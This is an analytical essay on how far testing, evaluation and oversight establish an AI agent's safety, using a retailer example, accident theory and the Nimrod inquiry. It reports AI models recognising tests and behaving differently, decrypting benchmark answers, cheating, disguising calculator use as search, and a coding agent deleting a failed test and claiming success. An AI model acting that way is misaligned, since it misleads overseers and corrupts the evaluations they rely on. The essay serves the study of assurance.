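The figure of 3 in 10,000 comes from a standard calculation. If the agent fails with probability p in each conversation, the chance that it passes all n randomly chosen tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. This bound is close to 3/n, so for 10,000 tests it is about 0.0003.

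At a million conversations a day, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 300 failures daily. The agent may fail much less often, or never, but 10,000 tests without a failure can't rule out that rate.

| Random tests without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures a day that the bound still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in a million | 3 |
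| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1 |

A single failure in 10,000 tests raises the bound to about 4.7 in 10,000. If the retailer fixes the fault, the other 9,999 tests don't count as passes for the new version, because the retailer ran them on the old one.

Rarer harms require much more testing. Strigini (2021) cites a calculation by RAND, an American research organisation, that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they cause about one death per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

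The retailer can learn more from each test by focusing on conversations where the harm can happen. If one conversation in 500 concerns a recalled product, a random sample of 10,000 contains only about twenty of them. Suppose the retailer instead runs all 10,000 tests on such conversations and finds no mistake. The bound is then 3 in 10,000 of those conversations, or 0.6 in a million of all conversations, which meets the target even without the filter. But this depends on the share of recall conversations staying at one in 500. After the recall of a popular charger, that share might rise to one in 20, and the bound would rise to 15 in a million.

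### What has to be true of the tests

Bloomfield and Rushby warn that establishing even a failure rate of one in 1,000 by testing is very demanding. The tests must be a random sample of real use, in an environment that behaves like the real one, and whoever judges the results must recognise every failure. The system must also stay the same, and the future must resemble the past.

A small gap in the sample can matter a great deal. Suppose the retailer leaves out very long conversations, which make up 1% of the total, and the agent gives false reassurance in one in 1,000 of them. The tests will miss these failures, which add ten false reassurances a day before the filter acts. Reviewers' mistakes also weaken the result. If they overlook half of the agent's failures, 10,000 tests with no failures found support an upper bound of 6 failures in 10,000 rather than 3.

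For a system to count as unchanged, more than its version number must stay the same. An agent that stores notes about its customers may behave differently after six months because the notes have piled up. Attackers may also have learned how to mislead it. Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to check for such changes over time before extrapolating from any test.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one way to sample real use before release. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations, remove the old model's last reply from each, and have the new model write a replacement. An automated grader counts the undesirable replies. The retailer could do the same with last month's customer conversations.

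OpenAI also checked its predictions after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues finalized their predictions for 20 types of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 before they looked at measurements from real use. Across several releases, the median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but there were 35.2, about 21 times as many. They think the main cause of the error was a mismatch between the simulation and the real environment.

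These results are useful, but they don't support a claim about very rare harm. Overall, the predictions for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, although they usually did better where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Williams and colleagues also excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files, so their estimates apply best to the remaining traffic. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, an agent that sends a million messages a day could misbehave five times a day.

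### When the model recognises the test

Even if a sample matches real use in every way the retailer thinks to measure, the model may be able to distinguish the test from real use. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a mixture of tests and real conversations and asked them to classify each one. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models in the study.

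This experiment measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, but models also do it unprompted. Li and colleagues describe 2025 tests in which Apollo Research, a safety organisation, looked for scheming by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In some sets of these tests, the model reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reported that a newer model had recognised a test of web searching, found the encrypted answers and decrypted them. Its score in those cases was not evidence of how well it searches.

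A model that recognises a test may behave better because it expects someone to judge it, or worse because it thinks its actions have no consequences. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose changed its success rate substantially, and telling it a false purpose changed the rate substantially in the opposite direction. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

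Other evidence points the other way. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment on a task that invites cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after the experimenter added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line only reduced the previous version's cheating rate from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. The result may also be compatible with what Hsu and Arnesen found, because the added line hinted at what the benchmark was measuring.

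Developers don't always report how much a model's awareness of being tested affects safety results. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, which examined the model's internal states as well as its words. Awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether this made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

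A larger sample reduces random error, but not the bias that arises when an agent recognises tests and behaves better in them. Suppose the retailer's agent really fails once in 2,000 conversations, or 500 times a day. In 10,000 tests it should fail about five times, and the chance of a clean result is less than 1%. If it recognises four tests in five and makes no mistakes in those, it should fail only about once, and the chance of a clean result rises to 37%. If it recognised every test, even a million clean results would be no evidence of how it treats customers.

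If a model does worse in tests than in use, the bound will instead be too pessimistic, which is safer but may keep a useful system out of service. The retailer can't know which correction to make until it has compared the same behaviour in tests and in use.

Replaying real conversations makes it harder for a model to recognize that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of OpenAI's simulated ones as tests, compared with almost 100% of traditional tests. Agents are harder to test this way because a replayed agent may need files and websites that have since changed, so OpenAI had another language model imitate the agent's tools. At first, a judge asked to tell simulated runs from real ones mistook the simulation for the real run in only 11.6% of comparisons. This rose to 49.5%, or nearly chance, once the imitating model had extra material, such as the code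 the agent had been working on and a record of earlier tool responses.

### Why hours without failure count for so little

Even a test that meets every condition is weak evidence about a longer period of use. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a system that has run for n hours without failure has only about a 50–50 chance of running another n hours without failure, if we know nothing else about it.

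One way to derive this is to treat every possible failure probability as equally likely before testing. After n clean tests, the chance of passing m more is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). When m equals n, this is just over half. After 10,000 clean tests, the retailer's agent would have about a 1% chance of getting through its first million conversations without a failure.

Airliners must meet a far stricter standard. A failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the life of all aircraft of that type. All the aircraft of a modern type together make between 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the acceptable rate is about one failure per billion hours. By the 50–50 rule, engineers would need a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 115,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century.

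Airliners do meet this standard, because engineers also examine how the system works and how it was built, in enough detail to be confident that few or no dangerous faults remain. The 50–50 rule assumes nobody has this extra information.

### How prior confidence stretches the evidence

Suppose this examination leaves the engineers 95% confident that a system has no dangerous faults. If it does have some, nobody knows how often they would cause a failure. In conservative Bayesian inference, as *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains, the assessor considers every set of starting beliefs that fits what is known, updates each one with the test results, and reports the least favourable answer. Bloomfield and Rushby say that, by this method, n hours without failure make it likely that the system will run for another 10n hours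 without one.

Take 1,000 hours of testing followed by 10,000 hours of use. A system without faults will survive both. If a faulty one fails with probability p in each hour, the chance that a system which passed the tests will also survive the period of use is:

[0.95 + 0.05 × (1 − p)¹¹⁰⁰⁰] / [0.95 + 0.05 × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰]

The worst value of p is about one failure in 4,000 hours, rare enough for the tests to miss but common enough to appear in use. Even then, the chance of 10,000 hours without failure is 96.4%. Without the prior confidence, the formula behind the 50–50 rule would give about 9%.

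Most of that 96.4% comes from the 95% confidence the engineers started with, so anyone who receives such a claim should ask how they justified that starting figure. Engineers usually can't justify such high initial confidence in an AI model, which is another reason to add a conventional guard, as *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) suggests for self-driving cars. The retailer's engineers might be 95% confident in a short program that looks up recalled products, but not in the language model.

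The remaining doubt can account for most of the risk. Strigini (2025) describes engineers who are 90% confident that the chance of an accident on each mission is one in ten million. If they are wrong, it could be one in 100. Taking both possibilities into account, the overall chance is about one in 1,000, almost all of which comes from the possibility that they are wrong. Strigini suggests adding a "backup claim" that would hold even if the main analysis failed. If the engineers could show that the chance would still be no worse than one in 10,000 in that case, the overall figure would fall to about one in 100,000. The retailer might likewise ask what would limit the harm if its filter were faulty.

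### Renewing the claim from experience

Even a tenfold gain doesn't make a billion hours of testing feasible. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes the resulting circular problem, in which developers can only resolve their uncertainty about a car's safety by deploying it at scale, but that uncertainty makes deployment hard to justify.

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose that the operator start with limited use, chosen to keep the risk acceptable, and extend it as evidence of safe operation accumulates. Bloomfield and Rushby apply this to a new aircraft. Only a few are flying in the first year, so the operator may need confidence in only 100,000 hours of use, which takes 10,000 hours of testing. After that year, testing and flight together provide 110,000 failure-free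 hours, enough to support another 1.1 million. If each period is as long as the evidence allows, the fifth will cover more than a billion hours.

The method depends on a clean record, and AI agents rarely have one. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, reports that coding agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. Such a record can't support a claim that the agent reports its work honestly, though it might still support a claim that the agent has never destroyed a customer's data, if other safeguards prevented that every time.

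The retailer has a similar problem. Even at the tolerable rate, its agent will mislead about one customer a day, so the retailer can't wait for a month in which no one is misled. It could apply bootstrapping to fires and injuries, which should be much rarer, and check separately that the number of misled customers stays within the limit. It also has to find out when customers are hurt, because injuries may go unreported if nobody asks about them.

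Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of self-driving cars, objects to bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience. Bloomfield and Rushby say he accepts the method when it starts from justified prior confidence, but points out that early users bear more risk, and they agree with him about the risk. If the operator is equally confident of no failure in each period, and the second period has about ten times as many hours, the estimated risk per hour must be about ten times higher in the first. The aircraft may be equally safe in both periods, but less is known about it when the first passengers fly.

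Bloomfield and Rushby reply that this is ethical because the estimated risk is tolerable from the start and experience only reduces it further. The reply is sound as long as somebody set the tolerable level beforehand and nobody raises it to meet a launch date. It doesn't fully answer the complaint about fairness, because later users benefit from risks that earlier ones took. A retailer can start with customers who have agreed to a trial, but the maker of a self-driving car can't get the same agreement from every pedestrian.

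### The argument for safety as ongoing practice

Bootstrapping renews confidence because a fleet grows and gains experience. There is also a more general argument for renewing it:

1. How safe a system is depends on the system, its use and its setting.
2. These change while the system is in service.
3. A safety finding covers only the system, use and setting that somebody assessed.
4. Therefore, people who rely on the finding have to keep renewing their confidence while the system is in service.

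Aviation practice supports the premise that safety depends on use and setting. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but approves software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. This is because hazards are in the environment. A command to lower the nose is dangerous near the ground but may be harmless at altitude. Some findings do carry over between settings. Well-tested code is valuable everywhere, just as good metal is, but it doesn't show that the aircraft is safe.

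The premise about change is factual, and it is true of some systems but not others. The retailer's agent would change often, because the vendor updates the model, the retailer adds products and tools, and customers find new ways to use it. Someone has to watch for such changes after release, and the organisation responsible can become worse at this over time. Even an unmodified system may face different conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that stays in one city with the same software. In winter, 14% of the situations it meets are adverse, such as a wet road in the dark, compared with 9% in summer.

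The same example shows that the premise about what a finding covers is too strong if it means that old evidence becomes worthless. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give the winter evidence partial weight. They assume that an assessor is 90% confident that the car is at least as safe in summer as in winter, and combine this with the results from both seasons, again taking the worst case. In their example, 1,000 winter situations without a failure count for only about as much as 120 summer ones, even though summer conditions are probably easier. More winter driving helps less and less, because it can't remove the doubt about whether the car is at least as safe in summer. They have not yet extended the method to software updates, where it may be harder to justify believing that the new version is no worse.

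A more accurate premise is that a finding supports confidence in new conditions only as far as someone can justify comparing them with the old ones. The argument still works with this premise, but it doesn't require the operator to repeat every test after every change. If the retailer corrects a spelling mistake in the agent's greeting, nearly all its evidence probably still applies. If it lets the agent issue repair instructions, it creates a hazard that none of the earlier tests covered.

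The hardest case for the argument is a frozen system in a stable setting, such as a bottling machine with a camera that stops the blades when it detects a hand. Nobody updates the model, the machine has no network connection, the lighting is constant, and the same trained staff do the same job every day. The premise about change is then almost false, and a single approval covers as much later use as it ever can. Someone still has to check that the setting is stable, since a new supplier of blue gloves could make hands harder to detect.

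The approval may also have been wrong from the start. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, argue that this uncertainty affects every assessment made before operation, however thorough, and give the 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples. The numbered argument considers only change, but the possibility of an undetected mistake gives the factory a reason to keep looking even if nothing changes.

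For the bottling machine, this need not take much work. If the factory records every late camera reaction, each year without one is further evidence that the original approval was right, and a single one is a reason to reopen it. The retailer can't rely on its old evidence in the same way, because next year it will have a different agent, different products and customers with new questions.

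## Why well-designed oversight can still fail

An operator that has to keep renewing its confidence in a system needs people to do the work, and it usually gives them rules to follow. A governance design is sound if it controls the hazard whenever everyone does their part and its stated assumptions hold. This leaves plenty of room for failure. Somebody may not do their part, or an assumption may turn out to be false, and people can then get hurt even though the reasoning behind the design contains no mistake. (Logicians would call such a design valid. They keep "sound" for arguments whose premises are also true.)

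The online retailer, for example, might release 20 new versions of its customer agent a year and require a review board to approve each one before it reaches customers. The board spends ten working days examining the development team's test results. The retailer also writes down the assumptions behind this design: the test results are complete, the reviewers get all ten days, and the filter that stops false reassurance can recognise every recalled product by its code.

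### A ten-day review in three days

Suppose two of the 20 versions are hazardous, meaning they would label recalled products as safe more often than the retailer's limit allows. With ten days, the board catches 90% of hazardous versions. It therefore misses 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 a year, or one every five years, which the retailer considers tolerable.

Then a competitor launches a better agent. The development team starts handing over its results seven working days late, but the launch dates don't change, so the board has three days for each review instead of ten. In that time it catches only 60% of hazardous versions, so of the two a year, 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 get through, or one every fifteen months. The paperwork doesn't show the change, because the written procedure still specifies ten days, the same people sign the same form, and an auditor counting the forms would find 20 completed reviews out of 20.

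The outcomes don't reveal the change quickly either. The board used to block 1.8 versions a year on average and now blocks 1.2, which a manager could easily mistake for better work by the developers. If the board's chances of catching the two hazardous versions are independent, it catches both, and so prevents any hazardous release, in 81% of years with the full review and 36% with the rushed one. Many hazardous releases will also do no harm. If one in four injures somebody, the rushed review leads to an injury only about once in five years.

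### Safeguards that interact

The board could at least notice that it had lost seven days. An assumption can also become false without anyone noticing, even when everyone does their job properly.

In *Normal Accidents* (1999, first published in 1984), Perrow names two properties that together make a major accident almost inevitable in the long run. One is complexity, which means that no single operator can immediately foresee what an action will do elsewhere in the system. The other is tight coupling, which means that one event leads to the next with "no slack or buffer or give" (quoted in *when accidents are normal*). Perrow calls the resulting accidents "normal" because they come from the system's ordinary characteristics, though they may still be very rare.

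The retailer's warehouse might change the format of its product codes while the recall list still uses the old ones. The filter then looks up each product, finds no match and lets the message through, as it was designed to do for products that have not been recalled. An alarm would sound if the filter crashed, but the filter is running normally. The review board never saw the change, because the change did not involve a new version of the agent. At a million conversations a day, the agent handles about 125,000 in the three hours before anyone notices. If it gives false reassurance in 3 conversations in 10,000, the highest rate its earlier tests could not rule out, it will have told about 38 customers that a recalled product is safe.

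Perrow argues that adding warnings and safeguards increases complexity and can create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) mentions two pressure gauges at Three Mile Island that confused the operators by giving conflicting readings. The retailer may do better to loosen the coupling instead. If the filter held back every message about a product whose code it didn't recognise, the new codes would create a queue of annoyed customers, but nobody would be falsely reassured.

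High reliability theory tries to explain how some organisations run complex and dangerous systems for decades without a major accident. Williams and Yampolskiy list the traits that researchers have found in such organisations, including constant training, redundancy, and a strong shared culture that lets staff make decisions on the spot. They also describe an attempt to reconcile the two theories by taking time into account. An accident that is certain to happen eventually may not matter if the expected wait is far longer than the system's life. If accidents happen on average once in 10,000 years, a system that runs for five years has about a 0.05% chance of having one.

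Aviation is a good argument against reading Perrow too fatalistically. *Safety III* (2026), a paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), calls the reduction in aviation accidents spectacular and credits a whole system organised around reducing them. Perrow's theory also has no unit for measuring complexity or coupling, so nobody can use it to calculate when the retailer will have an accident. It is more useful as a reason to look for interactions that no single team is responsible for.

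### How practice drifts towards danger

The review board could also lose its seven days gradually, without anyone deciding to weaken the review. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described how this happens. He pictured an organisation's work as moving within three boundaries, beyond which the organisation goes bankrupt, the staff have more work than they can bear, or they can no longer work safely. Managers press for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to do the job, so both push the work away from the first two boundaries and towards the third. The caption to Rasmussen's diagram, which *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021) reproduces, describes this migration as "very likely" where the pressures are strong.

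| Working days the board gets | Share of hazardous versions it catches | Hazardous releases a year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.2 | 5 years |
| 7 | 80% | 0.4 | 2 years 6 months |
| 5 | 70% | 0.6 | 1 year 8 months |
| 3 | 60% | 0.8 | 1 year 3 months |

Each step in this invented sequence adds one hazardous release every five years, far too few for the board to notice from one year to the next, but the time saved is obvious immediately. Having several layers of protection can hide the drift further, because when one layer weakens, the others usually prevent harm. The reviewers and the filter's engineers may also each skip checks because they know about the other group's safeguard.

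*Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduced the drift under pressure for better performance. This shows that Rasmussen's account is coherent. But the simulation's builders based it on his description, so the result doesn't show how often real organisations behave this way.

In Rasmussen's account, people's behaviour moves towards the boundary. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how their idea of where the boundary lies can move as well. She studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. On the shuttle programme's second flight, in 1981, hot gas had eroded one of the rubber rings that sealed the joints of a booster rocket, although the design allowed for no erosion. Engineers studied the damage, found that the seal still had a safety margin, and accepted the risk. More damage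 appeared on later flights that also returned safely, and the engineers came to expect it. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. By her account, most of the people involved believed they were following the rules, and they had analysed the damage and documented their decisions.

The retailer's board could do the same with a fault it doesn't fully understand. Perhaps the agent sometimes ignores recall notices that are less than an hour old. The board approves one version with this fault, and nobody is hurt. If the fault hurts somebody in one release out of 20, there is a 77% chance that five releases in a row will be harmless. By then the board may have moved the fault from its list of reasons to block a version to its list of "known issues".

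### Four ways a review board can lose control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control, an approach that covers both sudden interactions and slow drift. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies her theory to AI. In this theory, a controller, which can be a person, a board or a program, sends commands to a process, gets feedback about the results, and chooses its next command using its picture of the process, called a process model. An accident happens when the controls fail to keep the system within certain limits, called safety constraints.

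System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such failures in advance. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draw a diagram of who controls what. Next they go through every command and ask how it could be unsafe. A handbook that Leveson and John Thomas published in 2018 gives four kinds of unsafe control action. The retailer's board could commit all four:

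| Unsafe control action | What the board might do |
|---|---|
| Failing to give a command that safety requires | It doesn't block a hazardous version |
| Giving a command that creates a hazard | It orders a return to an older version that can't read the current recall list |
| Giving a command too early, too late or in the wrong order | It approves a version before the results on recalled products arrive |
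| Stopping a command too soon or continuing it too long | It limits a new version to 1% of customers for four weeks but lifts the limit after three days |

The analysts then look for causes. A rushed review leads to the failure in the top row because the board gets too little feedback in the time available. A board with plenty of time could still have a false process model if it wrongly believes that the vendor hasn't changed the underlying model. Or the board could correctly block a version, but an engineer could still release it with a tool that doesn't require the board's signature.

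A retailer that considered only wrongly approved versions would miss some of these. Returning to an older version feels cautious, so the written procedure may well let the board order it without any review. STPA does not estimate how often each failure will happen, and its results are limited by how well the analysts know the way the board really works. Barrett and colleagues also limit their framework to a simple control arrangement and have not yet fully extended it to systems with several AI agents or to AI that modifies its own training.

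### The Nimrod safety case

One well-documented failure of oversight that looked sound involved an aircraft without any AI. On 2 September 2006, XV230, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, investigated why that work had not prevented the accident.

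Safety cases had a good reputation in Britain by then. They had spread through its offshore oil industry after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people, and regulations of September 2002 required them for military aircraft. The Nimrod arrangements also looked sensible. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the analysis, a project team at the ministry was supposed to check and complete it, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. In the review's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave concluded that if these people had worked with proper skill and care, they would have found the fire risk and the aircraft would not have been lost.

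The hazard had developed over twenty years. Engineers fitted a hot-air pipe in about 1969, connected an air-conditioning pack to it in about 1979, and made in-flight refuelling equipment permanent in about 1989. Fuel could now overflow through a valve during refuelling, run back along the fuselage and reach the pipe, in a bay where no crew member could fight a fire. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, it is at least as likely as not that no part failed. The valve and the pipe both worked as designed, so the accident closely fits the type Perrow described.

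Anyone who consulted the safety case would have learned several things about the aircraft that were not true:

| According to the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| Fire detection and suppression protected the area | The area had neither |
| The hot pipe was in use only while the engines started | Crews used it routinely throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the outside of the pipe cooler | The insulation had gaps and was missing or in poor condition in places |
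| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 |

If the figure for leaks covered a whole aircraft, more than 3,400 Nimrods would have had to fly day and night to produce 30 leaks a year. Any Nimrod crew member could have corrected the entry about the pipe. But nobody at the Nimrods' base helped prepare the safety case, and Haddon-Cave (2017) said in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that very few people there knew it existed. The full version could be opened from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site.

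The checks on this work failed one after another. BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the one that destroyed XV230, and did not tell its customer how many remained. The ministry's team did not read BAE's reports carefully and later classed the fire hazard as "tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports. Haddon-Cave wrote that the ministry's team had "outsourced its thinking". A safety case should record how people reasoned about danger, but here they produced the document instead of doing that reasoning.

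Most of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But the early aircraft lacked the air-conditioning pack and the permanent refuelling equipment, so their record was poor evidence about the later aircraft. Fuel leaks had been common since the 1970s, and people got used to them, which Haddon-Cave describes with Vaughan's phrase "normalisation of deviance". There was also pressure of the kind Rasmussen described, as the ministry went through repeated reorganisations and cuts from 1998 and its logistics organisation set out to reduce costs by 20% in five years. The bursting of a hot-air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004 should have been a "wake up call".

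These parallels don't confirm the theories independently. Haddon-Cave knew the literature on accidents and devoted a chapter of the review to it, so he was likely to look for such patterns. The findings about false entries and unread reports are much firmer, since they don't depend on any theory.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he calls invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. He also recommended giving the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major role in preparing them. According to DE&S, the ministry's equipment organisation, the review also led to the creation of the Military Aviation Authority, an independent regulator.

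### Safety work and the safety of work

The people behind the Nimrod safety case held meetings, wrote reports and signed forms in the name of safety. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish between such activity and its intended result. *Safety work* is activity whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as audits, training and risk assessments. The *safety of work* is the prevention of injury, to which safety work may or may not contribute.

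Rae and Provan argue that evidence of safety work tends to replace evidence of the safety of work, because the safety of work is extremely difficult to measure. The retailer can count 20 completed reviews, but it can't count the hazardous versions that the board missed until somebody finds them. Rae and Provan don't conclude that safety work is pointless when it doesn't improve safety, because an organisation can't stay in business unless it convinces regulators, customers and its own staff that it is doing enough. This also explains why such work can continue for years.

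Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that safety professionals concentrated on administration, on demonstrating safety to others and on social tasks. They often could not say what a task was meant to achieve, and their advice came second to line managers' objectives. An ethnography can show how this happens in the places studied, but not how common it is elsewhere.

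The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* cites the Nimrod as an example of a "paperwork culture", in which employees spend their time arguing that a system is safe and little of it making the system safe. One remedy is to reduce the paperwork, and another is to measure the safety of work more directly. Over a year, the retailer could include ten versions with known faults among those the board reviews, without telling the reviewers which ones they are. A board that catches 90% of hazardous versions will find at least nine of the ten about 74% of the time, while a board that catches 60% will do so less than 5% of the time. The planted faults have to be about as hard to find as real ones, and the extra versions must not use up the time the board needs for genuine releases.

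### "Something a system does"

Resilience engineering is a school of safety research that studies how people keep systems working when conditions change. Its best-known idea, as worded in Hollnagel's *From protection to resilience* (2008), is that "safety is something a system does, rather than something a system has". For Hollnagel, a system includes the people and the organisation as well as the machinery. Hollnagel credits this idea to a 2006 book on resilience engineering, co-edited with David Woods and Leveson.

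Hollnagel contrasts two explanations of why systems are safe. Under "Theory W", they are safe because equipment is well designed and maintained, procedures are complete and correct, staff follow their training, and designers foresaw every contingency. A sound governance design is certain to work under roughly these conditions. Under "Theory Z", systems are safe because people notice design flaws, interpret procedures to suit the situation, and fix things that go wrong.

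Hollnagel thinks Theory W has become less realistic because many systems now change faster than anyone can fully describe them. The retailer's agent, with a new version every two and a half weeks, could easily be one of these systems. An organisation running such a system needs to be able to respond to trouble, monitor its own performance, anticipate new threats and learn from experience. Hollnagel still calls safety by design a requirement for the technical parts of a system, but one that management has to complement.

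The slogan is slightly oversimplified. In Habli's terms, it describes protection but leaves out freedom from unacceptable risk. It could also encourage an organisation to count its activities, which is a mistake given Rae and Provan's distinction. It would be more careful to say that safety is a condition that lasts only while people maintain it.

Leveson co-edited the 2006 book but objects to how Hollnagel describes other safety engineers. In *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020), she says the conventional approach he criticises has little or no resemblance to what those engineers have done for at least 70 years. If she is right, resilience engineering is less of a break with the past than its supporters suggest, though the advice to watch how a system behaves in service is still good.

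### Does a failure prove that the design was bad?

A critic could say that none of these designs was sound, because every organisation has deadlines and every reviewer makes mistakes, and a good design anticipates both. Leveson comes close to this position. According to the blog post *safe by design* (2020), she holds that accidents always come from design errors, because somebody failed to control a hazard, and that it is dangerous to rely on people to make up for the gaps. Resilience engineers answer that every design has gaps, so people will have to adapt anyway. The post suggests that both sides are right in their milder forms, since depending on human adaptation is dangerous and also inevitable. They still disagree about how well designers can predict a system's behaviour, and Leveson is more optimistic.

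The critic is right about the retailer. Software teams often deliver late, and the procedure could easily have allowed for this by starting the ten days when the complete results arrived and moving the launch date if necessary. The people who wrote the procedure had good reason to doubt their assumption and did nothing about it. Their design was sound, since it would have worked if the reviewers had got their ten days, but a good design also needs assumptions that are likely to hold and some way for people to find out when they don't.

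Part of the Nimrod case fits the objection too. Haddon-Cave points out that many of his criticisms were not new. An inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which began publishing its findings in 2001, had already heard that companies relied too much on outside consultants for their safety cases and that auditors tended to "chase paper trails". The ministry could have designed its own regime to avoid both problems.

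The design of an oversight system is harder to blame for a failure when it already included the remedy. The ministry's project team had a safety management plan and didn't follow it. QinetiQ's job was to catch poor work, but it signed off the safety case contrary to the relevant regulations. A second adviser, hired to check that the first one read the reports, might also have skipped them, and would have given everyone else another reason to assume that somebody had checked. It is also unfair to blame designers for an interaction that nobody could have found with reasonable effort at the time. The Nimrod's designers don't have that excuse, because earlier flights had shown that fuel could escape from the valve and get back into the fuselage.

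If the objection covers every failure, "sound" comes to mean "has not failed yet". Nobody could then judge a design before an accident, when judging it would be most useful, and a careless design would count as sound as long as luck kept it from failing.

Knowing the outcome makes it hard to sort these cases fairly. In *Prologue*, the opening of the 2006 book, Woods and Hollnagel complain that hindsight has often dominated efforts to improve safety. Rasmussen points out that nobody follows rules to the letter in practice, so an investigator who compares what people did with the rules can find a violation after almost any accident. Such findings are suspect because the same violation probably happened on many days when nothing went wrong.

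Investigators can reduce this bias by working from dated documents and establishing what each person knew at the time. If an engineer had warned the retailer's board about the agent, investigators should also count the other warnings the board received. An email that looks damning by itself may have been one of 400 warnings that year, only three of which were followed by trouble. Investigators could also mix the design with similar ones that never failed and show them all to experts who don't know what happened. If the experts object to it no more often than to the others, its flaw was probably visible only afterwards.

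The retailer can ask the board's designers to record, before the first review, how likely they think each assumption is to fail and what they have done about that risk. This makes it easier for an investigator to judge the designers by what they knew when they designed the board.

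## Diagnosing failures at AI developers in 2025 and 2026

AI developers have published accounts of several of their own recent failures, so outsiders can examine them much as they can the Nimrod case. Only one of the cases below, a flattering version of ChatGPT, involved a publicly released product. The others happened in tests or in a company's internal use of its models, although they affected outside people and organisations.

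An investigator who asks different questions about each case can easily find whatever cause they expected. These six apply to all of them:

1. What safeguard existed?
2. What did the people who designed it assume?
3. What happened?
4. How long did detection take?
5. Who noticed?
6. Did the design fail, or did its operation?

Detection time runs from the first harmful action until somebody who can stop it finds out. The people affected may hear much later, so an investigator should record that date too. The last question is whether the design or the operation failed. If the design would have worked had people followed it and had its assumptions held, the operation failed. Otherwise, the design failed.

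### The flattering update to GPT-4o

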